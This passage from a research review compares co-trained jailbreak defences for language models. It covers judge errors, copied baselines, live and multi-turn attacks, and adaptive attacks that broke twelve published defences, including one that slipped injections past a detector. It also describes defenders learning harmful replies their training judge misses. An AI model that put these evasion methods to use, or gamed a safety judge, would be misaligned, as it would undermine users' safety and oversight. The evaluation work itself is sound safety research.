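A judge turns a true ASR of $\alpha$ into an expected measurement of $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where TPR and FPR are again the shares of successes and failures that it flags. Suppose training lowers the true rate from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$ and the judge's error rates stay the same. Subtracting the two measurements, $m_0$ and $m_1$, gives

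$$m_0-m_1=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_0-\alpha_1).$$

Take a true fall from 70% to 10%, and a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. The measurements are

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=66\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=18\%.$$

The reported gain is 48 points instead of 60, and the relative reduction is 73% instead of 86%. Without the false positives, the measurements would be 63% and 9%, and the relative reduction would be the correct 86%. False negatives shrink both measurements by the same proportion, while false positives keep the measured rate above zero even for a perfectly safe defender.

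A very low ASR is therefore good evidence that the judge makes few false positives on that defender's replies. It doesn't measure false negatives, because the rate would also be near zero if the judge missed every harmful reply.

### When the judge that trains a model also tests it

The calculation assumed that the judge's error rate was the same before and after training. Training against the judge can change that rate, because a harmful reply that the judge misses earns the same harmlessness reward as a safe one.

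Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 70%. The judge catches the harmful answers to 60% of requests and misses those to the remaining 10%. Training then removes the answers that the judge catches and leaves refusals and missed answers in their original 3:1 ratio, so the model now refuses 75% of requests and gives harmful answers to 25%, all of which the judge misses. The true ASR has fallen from 70% to 25%, but the ASR measured by the judge has fallen from 60% to zero. Harmful answers that the judge misses have risen from 10% to 25% of requests.

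Self-RedTeam is partly protected against this because its defender also earns a reward for refusing harmful requests. A harmful answer wrongly labelled harmless still loses that reward unless the judge also mistakes it for a refusal. MAGIC has a similar reward.

| System | Judge in training | Main judge in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | WildGuard |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard |
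| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-32B or a 70B Llama | GPT-4o |
| AdvGRPO | GPT-4.1 | Each benchmark's recommended classifier |

In AdvGame's ablation, the defender trained on single scores earned higher rewards from the training judge than the defender trained on comparisons. But when GPT-4o judged them, its ASR on WildJailbreak was 30.8%, against 8.5% for the defender trained on comparisons. Paulus and colleagues could have picked the worse model if they had relied on the training judge.

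MAGIC has a similar warning sign. Wen and colleagues tested their defenders on HarmBench with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and again with GPT-4o as the judge in a separate test suite. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, on requests without an added jailbreak.

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

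The two tests give failure rates within a point of each other for the untouched model, but the failure rate for MAGIC is seven times higher with GPT-4o. MAGIC may have learned to produce harmful replies that Qwen3Guard misses. However, Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard, and its failure rate is also higher with GPT-4o, by a factor of four, so overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't be the whole explanation.

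WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may share some blind spots, so training against either one could produce replies that both miss. The separate test suite may also have used different judge instructions or defender settings.

Scoring the same saved replies with both judges would distinguish between the two explanations. For now, a difference in the test settings seems more likely, because Self-RedTeam kept its gains on HarmBench's stored jailbreaks when Paulus and colleagues retested it with GPT-4o as the judge.

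MAGIC still beat Self-RedTeam with GPT-4o as the judge, on these plain requests and on all five attack methods in the same test. The ranking of the two methods therefore doesn't depend on MAGIC's training judge, though the size of MAGIC's improvement might.

### The case that Self-RedTeam's gains are real

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection about shared judges and give three arguments against it.

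The first argument uses a 7B Qwen defender that they retrained with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested with WildGuard. Its WildJailbreak ASR was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard, and it did better than the untouched model on all nine measures of harmful behaviour. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, changing the training judge should have reduced them. This is their strongest argument, since only the training judge changed. It would fail only if the two classifiers shared many blind spots.

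Their second argument is that Self-RedTeam also lowered the ASR in tests with live attacks scored by other judges. A HarmBench classifier scored two of the attack methods and GPT-4o scored the third. The ASR fell for all three Qwen models under all three attacks, so the gains probably don't exist only in WildGuard's judgements. But the attacks changed along with the judges, so we can't tell from these results how much WildGuard inflated the original figures. The GPT-4o result for the 7B model is also weak evidence, because a fall from 88% to 80% on 50 harmful behaviours is a difference of only four behaviours.

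The third argument concerns XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench. Liu and colleagues say they scored these benchmarks against predefined labels and not with a guard model. A predefined label can record whether a *request* is harmful, but something still has to decide whether the model's new reply is a refusal or a harmful answer. According to their appendix, they cut each answer to 512 tokens and sent it to "the harmfulness or refusal classifier". If that classifier was WildGuard, these benchmarks are not independent of the training judge.

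They also say Self-RedTeam improves results on all four of these benchmarks, but the ordinary Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. Two other groups found no improvement on DAN.

Together, the first two arguments and the outside retests give good reason to think that Self-RedTeam's gains on disguised requests are mostly real. The label-based benchmarks add little further support.

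### A 14-point advantage that comes from copying

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their AdvGRPO defender answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, while AdvGame answered 81.2%. The AdvGame figure comes from AdvGame's paper, where the untouched model answered 82.4%, compared with 95.6% in AdvGRPO's own tests.

Of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, the number answered fell from 206 to 203 after AdvGame's training and stayed at 239 after AdvGRPO's. Only about one point of AdvGRPO's apparent 14-point advantage therefore arose during training. GPT-4o is the most likely reason for AdvGame's lower scores, since the other three groups measured between 94.0% and 95.6% for the original model.

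AdvGRPO's table also copies its result for Self-RedTeam. It lists a score of 82.8% after Self-RedTeam training and 95.6% before, which makes it look as though the training made the model refuse far more often. Paulus and colleagues, who produced the 82.8%, had measured a slight rise from 82.4%.

Copying a score from another paper can make a gain look like a loss. In its own paper, AdvGame raised the untouched model's score on IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 29.4% to 30.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the 30.7% but measured the untouched model themselves, at 31.3%.

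On WildJailbreak, the copying probably disadvantages AdvGRPO. The table compares its defender's 31.7%, from a set-up where the untouched model scored 85.9%, with AdvGame's 8.5%, from one where the untouched model scored 69.6%. AdvGame would probably still do better in the same set-up, but by a smaller margin.

### Columns that may cover different prompts

HarmBench and WildGuardTest each contain plain harmful requests and disguised ones. The AdvGame and Self-RedTeam figures in AdvGRPO's table match the results for disguised requests in AdvGame's paper. Bullwinkel and colleagues specify the disguised subset for WildJailbreak but don't name a subset for HarmBench or WildGuardTest. The untouched model's scores, in percent, are some evidence of which subsets were used.

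| Results from | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, disguised | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 16.3 | 27.8 | 2.7 | 30.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | 25.0 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 36.5 |

The AdvGRPO paper reports 18.8% on HarmBench, which is between the two plain scores and well below the disguised ones. This suggests that it used the plain test set, and the number of prompts supports this. The paper's three HarmBench results, 18.8%, 8.1% and 4.7%, correspond to 60, 26 and 15 prompts out of 320. The plain set has about 320 prompts, while the disguised set that Liu and colleagues used has 1,500. Only about a third of percentages with one decimal place correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 320, so all three results would do so by chance about once in 30 times.

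On WildGuardTest, AdvGRPO's score of 23.7% for the untouched model is far above the scores for plain requests and somewhat below those for disguised requests. It could cover both kinds of request together, or only disguised requests graded by a more lenient judge.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on these two benchmarks. Both methods have an ASR of 4.7% on HarmBench, but if AdvGRPO's figure covers plain requests, AdvGame achieved the same score on a harder test.

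### Llama: one copied baseline and one retrained

MAGIC reports its own tests of Self-RedTeam's Qwen models but copies the Llama results from the Self-RedTeam paper. For Llama, its table therefore compares Self-RedTeam scores judged by WildGuard with MAGIC scores judged by Qwen3Guard.

On WildJailbreak this has little effect on the comparison, because the two papers report similar figures for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Self-RedTeam lowered the ASR from 67.5% to 21.4%, a reduction of 68%, and MAGIC lowered it from 65.9% to 14.7%, a reduction of 78%. On HarmBench's plain requests the starting points differ more, at 16.3% in Self-RedTeam and 9.4% in MAGIC. Self-RedTeam's final ASR of 4.4% is a reduction of 73% from its own starting point, but only 53% if measured from MAGIC's.

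The choice of MAGIC result affects the comparison more than the copying does. In the ablation in MAGIC's appendix, the full method has a WildJailbreak ASR of 28.1% on Llama, nearly double the 14.7% in the main table. With the appendix figure, MAGIC's reduction would be 57%, which is smaller than Self-RedTeam's.

Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam version of Llama with the public code instead of copying published results. Its results were quite different from the original's. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% in the original paper. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas the original's fell only from 24.7% to 21.4%.

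These results look more like the version of Self-RedTeam without the supervised loss, which answered 85.2% of the disguised harmless requests and had a win rate of 17.7%. The retraining may have left that loss out, or the method may vary a lot between runs. Either way, on Llama, AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam in conversational quality is partly due to a weak retrained copy of Self-RedTeam. The Qwen comparison is more reliable because it uses the Self-RedTeam developers' own model.

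### Training requests and test prompts from one dataset

Like Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC take their training requests from the plain parts of WildJailbreak and test on its disguised parts. The defenders in all three papers train on requests that come from the same project as the test prompts and probably cover similar subjects, though they don't train on the test prompts themselves.

A good WildJailbreak score therefore shows that a defender can handle new disguises for familiar kinds of request, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar harms. AdvGame overlaps further with the test because Paulus and colleagues validated it on 256 disguised harmful and 256 disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. If they chose settings or checkpoints using those results, they tuned the defender for this kind of test, even if the final test used other prompts.

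AdvGRPO takes only its harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and its harmful ones come from AdvBench. With the 7B attacker, its ASR still fell by 63% on WildJailbreak, compared with 35% on DAN. So a defender can improve a lot on WildJailbreak without training on the dataset's harmful requests, though the overlap may explain part of AdvGame's lead over AdvGRPO.

Researchers could measure the effect by grouping the harmful requests by subject, leaving some subjects out of training, and comparing the ASR on those subjects with the ASR on the rest.

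### What a reader can still recover

The simplest fix is to compare each defender with the unmodified model from the same paper. This table does so for Qwen2.5 7B. The first two results columns cover WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and the last two show the percentage-point change in the share of harmless requests answered.

| Defender | ASR, % | Reduction in points (relative, %) | Disguised harmless | XSTest |
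|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 37.5 (43) | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 50.3 (72) | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 54.2 (63) | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 64.7 (75) | −10.4 | −2.0 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 61.1 (88) | −5.6 | −1.2 |

This removes the false XSTest gap, and every method still has a large reduction in ASR, but it doesn't produce a reliable ranking. AdvGame has the largest relative reduction, while AdvGRPO with the 14B attacker has the largest reduction in points, partly because it started from a higher ASR. False positives distort both measures, and a defender trained against its test judge may have an unfair advantage on either.

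A second repair uses Self-RedTeam as a common reference, since both Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested it on Qwen. If each judge's error rates are the same for every defender, a straight line converts one paper's scores into the other's. On WildJailbreak, the untouched model and Self-RedTeam are 25.9 points apart in MAGIC's paper and 28.5 points apart in AdvGame's. MAGIC's 19.8% then becomes

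$$41.1-\frac{28.5}{25.9}\,(44.2-19.8)\approx 14.3\%$$

on AdvGame's scale, which is still above AdvGame's own 8.5%.

The same method fails on WildGuardTest, where it converts MAGIC's 2.3% into about −13%, which is impossible. Either the judges' error rates must differ between defenders or the two groups must have run the tests differently, so the WildJailbreak estimate isn't trustworthy either, even though it looks plausible.

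The cleanest existing comparison is between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues ran both defenders through the same tests and used GPT-4o as the judge, which neither defender had trained against. AdvGame had a much lower WildJailbreak ASR than Self-RedTeam (8.5% against 41.1%) and answered slightly fewer of the disguised harmless requests (94.4% against 98.4%), though it also used more computation and a larger training judge. No comparable test covers AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO together. Such a test would require no new training if the groups shared their defenders, and publishing the replies would let other researchers score them again with any judge.

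## Tests with attackers the defence has not met

Real attackers can adjust their prompts after seeing how a defender replies, but WildJailbreak's prompts were fixed before any of these defenders existed. Three of the four co-training groups therefore also ran live attacks, which respond to the model under test. Gains are often smaller against live attacks than on stored prompts, and no group tried the strongest kind of attacker.

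### Four kinds of test

The easiest test uses stored prompts, as the benchmarks in the last section do. Researchers can also run a standard attack program, which is published software that searches for prompts that break a given model. The program adapts to the model, but it wasn't designed against this particular defence, and testers often leave it at its default settings. A third option is to use the attacker that trained alongside the defence. The hardest test uses a new attacker that researchers optimise against the finished defence, ideally knowing how the defence works. Estimating exploitability requires this last kind of attacker.

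| System | Stored prompts | Standard programs | Training partner | New attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Yes | PAIR, AutoDAN, X-Teaming | Training curves only | No |
| AdvGame | Yes | PAIR, TAP, GCG | Yes, ten tries | No |
| MAGIC | Yes | PAIR, TAP, GCG, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, X-Teaming | Yes, one try | No |
| AdvGRPO | Yes | None | Training curves only | No |

In PAIR, a language model writes an attack, reads the reply and revises the attack. TAP develops several versions at once and drops the weak ones. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to write readable prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo also reuses strategies from earlier requests. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several messages. GCG, the token search from the first section, needs access to the model's internals and usually produces gibberish.

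The published results for these programs do not include the static controls used in the ablations, such as Self-RedTeam's fixed-list defender and MAGIC's frozen-attacker defender. They therefore show how much harder a co-trained model is to attack than the original model, but not how much of that improvement comes from using an attacker that learns.

### The same programs, stored and live

HarmBench's stored jailbreaks include prompts that PAIR, TAP and GCG generated against other models. Paulus and colleagues ran the three programs directly against each Qwen2.5-7B defender, using HarmBench's default settings. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

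| Defender | Stored jailbreaks | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

Every live attack succeeded more often than the stored prompts, though the judges may differ between columns, so comparisons within a column are safer. Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of the stored prompts by 47%, but those of PAIR and TAP by only 17%. AdvGame's reductions shrank much less, from 85% on the stored prompts to 84% under PAIR and 80% under TAP.

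Self-RedTeam's measured gain under PAIR also varies between research groups. Liu and colleagues found that the ASR for their 7B Qwen fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, a reduction of 39%. Wen and colleagues found a fall from 44.4% to 31.9%, or 28%, and the reduction in Paulus and colleagues' results was 17%. Outside retests had roughly confirmed the original gains on most of the stored benchmarks, but a live attack has more settings that can differ, including the attacker model and the number of revisions. Even when both used HarmBench's version of PAIR, Liu's and Paulus's groups measured ASRs of 30.5% and 45.0% for the same untouched model, so a single PAIR figure is a rough measurement.

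### Whether unreadable attacks count

AdvGame's 30-point lead under PAIR disappears under GCG, where its ASR is 25.3%, compared with 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam's lead here means little, since it amounts to about six of HarmBench's 320 test requests, and on Llama 3.1 8B AdvGame was ahead by a point.

Paulus and colleagues do not aim to stop this kind of attack and leave it to a separate filter. AdvGame does far better than the other defence when attackers type readable requests, but the two are about equal when attackers can also compute gradients and no filter is in place.

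An attacker who can compute gradients normally has the model's weights, and so has easier options than GCG. Paulus and colleagues also tested a Llama whose refusals someone had already removed, and it gave harmful answers to 78.1% of HarmBench's requests with no attack applied. GCG is probably a bigger worry when a string found on an open model also works on a closed one, which the live results don't measure.

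Self-RedTeam's low GCG figure may also overstate its robustness. GCG usually searches for a string that makes the reply begin with a phrase of agreement, but Self-RedTeam's defender learned to begin with private reasoning. If the testers kept that format, GCG was optimising for an opening the defender rarely produces. An attacker who knew this would change the target, whereas GCG at its default settings would not.

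### Some of the standard attacks were very weak

Wen and colleagues ran the widest set of programs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are below, in percent. In self-screening, a defence that needs no extra training, the model checks its own reply and blocks it if it looks harmful.

| Defender | No attack | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
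| Untouched | 25.6 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 47.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-screening | 24.1 | 28.8 | 37.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4 | 22.5 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 66.9 |
| MAGIC | 13.4 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 54.7 |

MAGIC has the lowest rate in every column. But GCG succeeded less often than plain requests against both MAGIC and the unmodified Llama (20.6% with GCG and 26.7% without, for Llama), so the GCG results are almost no evidence of robustness. GCG probably did badly because Wen and colleagues ran it for only 50 steps of 128 candidates, or 6,400 in total, which is a fortieth of the usual 256,000. PAIR and TAP had three rounds each, with a 7B model writing the attacks.

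AutoDAN-Turbo was by far the most effective program on Qwen. The 7B MAGIC defender reduced its success rate by 27%, to 54.7%, compared with reductions of 43% or more for the other programs. MAGIC lowered the AutoDAN-Turbo rate more on the other models, from 79.1% to 30.3% on the 14B Qwen and from 59.7% to 26.6% on Llama, so the 7B result doesn't show that co-training generally helps less as attacks get stronger.

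These figures are also noisier than they look. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 14 points higher with self-screening than without it, even though self-screening can only block replies and can't make the model answer a given prompt more harmfully. The attack must have found better prompts in the run with self-screening. Because AutoDAN-Turbo carries strategies from one request to the next, one good strategy found by chance can raise its success rate on many later requests.

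On Llama, self-screening came close to MAGIC without any retraining. Its rate was 21.6% under PAIR, compared with 20.9% for MAGIC, and 28.1% under TAP, compared with 24.7%. The gap was wider under AutoDAN-Turbo, at 35.3% compared with 26.6%. Choosing fairly between the two would also require knowing the share of harmless requests that self-screening blocks.

### Attacks spread over several messages

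The gains shrink most when the attack spans several messages. Liu and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 50 harmful requests, with ten attack plans per request and three messages per plan. After training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88% to 80% for the 7B Qwen and from 76% to 66% for the 14B model. The 3B model improved more, from 88% to 62%. Wen and colleagues used 158 requests and a larger attacker model. In their test, the ASR was 94.9% for the original 7B Qwen, 89.9% for Self-RedTeam and 85.4% for MAGIC.

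Part of this comes from the scoring. A request counts as broken if any of its ten plans works, so the ASR can stay near the ceiling even if each plan works less often. Wen and colleagues also report the share of individual plans that worked, which avoids the problem. That share was 50.7% for the untouched model, 50.4% for Self-RedTeam and 43.0% for MAGIC. Self-RedTeam's reduction is therefore close to zero, and MAGIC's is 15%, compared with 72% on WildJailbreak's single prompts.

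Most of what these defenders learned did not carry over to conversations. That is not very surprising for Self-RedTeam, which trained on single messages. Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns, but only by changing the attacker's instructions, without first training the attacker on examples of multi-turn attacks.

### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. By the formula for repeated attempts in the first section, the chance of at least one success is

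$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%\quad\text{in ten tries, and}\quad 1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%\quad\text{in a hundred.}$$

This assumes that every try has the same chance whatever happened before. It can fail in either direction.

Requests may differ in difficulty. If the 5% came from one request in twenty that always works and nineteen that never do, a hundred tries per request would break no more requests than one try. The X-Teaming results lie between that case and fully independent tries. If each plan independently had a 43.0% chance of success, ten plans would break 99.6% of requests, leaving fewer than one of the 158 unbroken. MAGIC's defender actually resisted the attack on 23 of them.

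The same figures show where the improvement came from. Every successful plan belongs to a request that broke at least once, so dividing the plan rate by the ASR gives the average success rate on those requests:

$$\frac{50.7}{94.9}\approx 53\%\quad\text{before training,}\qquad \frac{43.0}{85.4}\approx 50\%\quad\text{after it.}$$

Training made 15 more requests hold out against all ten plans. The rest stayed about as easy to break as before.

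Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes repeated tries more dangerous than the formula suggests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared independent tries with tries that built on earlier replies. With the same number of queries, the attacker that built on earlier replies succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest with many queries.

The number of tries can change which defence looks better. Against the attackers they were trained with, AdvGame's 7B Qwen had an ASR of 11.3% and MAGIC's had 9.0%. But Paulus and colleagues counted an attack on AdvGame's model as a success if any of ten prompts worked, while Wen and colleagues allowed only one prompt against MAGIC's. If all tries were independent and all requests equally hard, 11.3% in ten tries would be about 1.2% per try, and 9.0% per try would be about 61% in ten. Those assumptions are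 too simple, and the two groups used different requests, but MAGIC's lower ASR is still no reason to think its defender was more robust.

### Why the training partner is an easy opponent

Wen and colleagues used 600 harmful requests to compare MAGIC's trained attacker with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B given the same instructions but no attack training. Training raised the attack success rate (ASR) against the original Qwen from 37.3% to 58.0%. Against MAGIC's defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%, so training gave no advantage. The researchers attribute this to the defender having trained on this attacker's way of rewriting requests. A low ASR against an attacker the defender trained with can therefore reflect familiarity with that attacker as well as general robustness.

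AdvGame suggests that what a defender learns from one attacker can also work against another it has not met. Paulus and colleagues trained several versions of their system and tested all the defenders with the attacker from one version. That attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time against the defender it had trained with and 8.8% of the time against a defender from another version, which had never met it. However, the two versions' attackers came from the same starting model and had nearly the same training, so they were probably similar.

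Training against an attacker can make a defender much more robust and still leave it vulnerable to that attacker. In AgentSafeEvo, which trains models that use software tools, Wang and colleagues had each attacker write tasks from 100 held-out seeds. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% of the time against the defender it had trained with.

*DACE* (2026), which describes a newer co-training method, reports attackers' results separately against defenders they trained with and defenders they had not met. The method rewards its attacker for variety and replays old attacks so that the defender doesn't forget them. Its tests with outside attackers use the same standard programs as MAGIC's tests.

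### What stronger attackers did to twelve other defences

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The attacks came from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked whichever they thought most likely to work. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training read the methods section of the defence's paper, then attacked each target in 32 separate runs of five tries, with its weights updated along the way. For the human attacks, more than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000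 in prizes. On a subset of the tasks where both were tried, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them succeeded every time.

Adaptive attacks often had a much higher ASR than stored ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an ASR of 2% on a benchmark's stored attacks and 96% under the evolutionary search. Liu and colleagues, who compared circuit breakers with Self-RedTeam, tested circuit breakers on Llama and found an ASR of 10.5% for HarmBench's stored jailbreaks. Under the reinforcement learning attack, circuit breakers had an ASR of 100% on HarmBench. The two tests may have used different models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 90 points.

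These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each original paper's way of testing, so the benchmarks and goals vary. They warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

### Does this apply to co-trained models?

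None of the twelve defences was a language model co-trained with an attacker. AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all came out after the study. The closest is Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections. It gives a language model a dummy task along with the suspicious text and flags the text if the model fails the task. Its developers fine-tuned the detector with a minimax objective, the approach from the first section, and reported that it missed almost no injections.

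Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker got past the detector in every case. It redefined the assigned task as the attacker's task, with nothing that looked like an interruption. The model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. The detector had probably not trained on attacks of this kind.

Data Sentinel is a single detector with a quite different job from answering requests safely, so its failure is weak evidence about Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. It does show that a minimax objective is not enough by itself. The wider study is a stronger reason for caution, because the co-training papers rely on the same kinds of evidence that had made the twelve defences look secure. Low attack success rates on stored prompts and against generic attack programs did not predict how those defences would do against a determined attacker, and there is no obvious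 reason why they would for co-trained models.

Nasr and colleagues give a reason to prefer co-training to training on a stored collection of attacks. They point out that in image classification, training on precomputed attacks failed under adaptive ones. Only training that optimised its attacks inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness, and that robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. Co-training also optimises its attacks during training, but its attackers may not explore enough of what a person could type, especially when they settle on a few tactics.

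### The nearest thing to the missing test

No published work appears to have trained a new attacker against a released Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or MAGIC defender. Two 2026 papers report similar tests on their own systems.

*CHASE* (2026) describes a system that trains its attacker and defender in rounds, with the attacker training again after each round against the hardened defender. Over three rounds, the attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But the successful attacks became less convincing, with their average score for convincingness falling from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.38. According to the paper, the attacker needed more attempts and could no longer both get past the defence and stay true to the original request. Anyone who looked only at the ASR would miss these setbacks for the attacker and conclude that the defender was losing.

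The other evidence concerns prompt injection. OpenAI has trained each of its main models since GPT-5.2 against successively stronger attacker models. Wallace and colleagues report that their newest attacker still found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, so training against one generation of attackers evidently did not make those models safe from later ones.

Neither result compares co-training with a static defence. To make that comparison, researchers could freeze Self-RedTeam's defender and its fixed-list control, train a new attacker against each with the same budget, and plot the ASR against the number of queries. If the co-trained model broke as quickly as the control, its advantage on WildJailbreak would be of little use against a determined attacker.

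### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

A common reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, as locks and passwords are. If a defence lowers the success rate per try from 50% to 5%, attackers need 20 tries on average instead of two, and many will give up. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence secure when a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

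Extra tries matter much more if each one carries a risk. Suppose a provider closes the attacker's account after a failed try with probability $d$, and each try succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of success before the account closes is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $d$ at 10%, an attacker whose tries succeed half the time has a 91% chance of getting through before losing the account. If only 5% of tries succeed, that chance falls to 34%. Without the risk of losing the account, both attackers would eventually succeed. Co-training and monitoring are therefore worth more together than either is alone, at least if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

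The extra effort an attacker needs varies a lot between attacks. AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate within its query limit from 45.0% to 7.2%, which would stop many casual attackers. Based on MAGIC's figures, an attacker using X-Teaming would need about 2.3 plans per success on average instead of 2.0, an increase that would deter hardly anyone.

The work of training an attacker can be spread over many attacks. MAGIC's attacker took a lot of compute to train, but it now needs only one attempt per request, and its training helps it against models it never trained on. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the trained attacker had a higher attack success rate than the untrained one, at 35.8% versus 25.0% on Llama and 64.2% versus 46.8% on Mistral. If someone publishes an attacker like this, or a prompt that works on many requests, others can use it with almost no extra work. When the defender's weights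 are public, as with Self-RedTeam's Qwen models, attackers can practise on a private copy for as long as they like without risking an account ban.

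## Image classifiers: robustness that depends on the attack

When an attack fails, either the model has few inputs that would fool it or the attack missed them. With language models it is hard to tell which explanation is right, because nobody can search all possible prompts. Image classifiers are easier to check, since gradients take little compute and researchers can compare a new defence with about a hundred published ones under one standard test.

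In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, without any attacker model, to see whether the learning method alone makes them harder to fool. Their classifier labelled 56% of images correctly under one attack, but 8% under another that could change the images by the same amount.

### Classification as a one-step game

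In this set-up, the network sees an image $x$ and gives each possible label a probability. The training program draws a label $a$, pays a reward of 1 if it matches the correct label $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the game ends there. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\cdot\mathbb{1}(a=y)\right],$$

where the last factor is the reward. Half of the time the program draws the label from the network's own probabilities, and half of the time it picks one at random, so that the network also tries labels it considers unlikely.

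As in the simplest reinforcement learning for language models, only right answers change the network, and each one produces the usual supervised update. With ten labels, the chance of a right guess is

$$0.5\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+0.05,$$

which lies between 5% and 55%. So the method amounts to supervised learning on a random selection of the images, weighted towards those that the network already gets right.

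Zou and colleagues compare four versions of each network: one trained by supervised learning (SL), one by reinforcement learning (RL), and one by each method combined with adversarial training (SL-adv and RL-adv). The adversarial training alters each image with a single gradient step, changing no colour value by more than 3/255. It then applies TRADES, which penalises the network when its outputs for an image and the altered copy differ.

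The four versions share an architecture and a batch size, but the supervised networks trained for 100 passes through the data and the reinforcement-learned ones for 2,000. On the same processor, this took about 20 minutes for the supervised networks and 300 for the others. In 2,000 passes, an image that the network handles well can produce up to 1,100 updates, compared with 100 in the supervised run.

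### From 5% to 56%

Image papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly under attack. The main attack here is projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated search that Mądry and colleagues used for training. Zou and colleagues ran it for 250 steps on a small six-layer network. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 5.0% for the supervised network and 55.8% for the reinforcement-learned one, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%. Robust accuracy rose less on harder datasets, from 2.5% to 13.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.7% to 18.0% on ImageNet-100.

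The attack's budget was unusual. Most CIFAR-10 defences face a limit on the change to any single colour value, written $\ell_\infty$ and usually set at 8/255. This attack instead had an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and the cap was 7.0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size averages

$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.126$$

per value (as a root mean square), or about 32 levels out of 255. It is four times the largest $\ell_2$ change possible within 8/255, and 14 times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 that is standard for this dataset.

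An attack with that much freedom should beat almost any undefended network, but this one often didn't. A supervised ResNet-18, a larger network with no defence, kept 46.1% accuracy. A failed attack is a likelier reason than the one Zou and colleagues give, which is that deeper networks with residual connections have smoother representations. RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, lists an undefended network that also has residual connections, and its accuracy is 0.00% at an $\ell_2$ limit of only 0.5.

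### What the other attacks found

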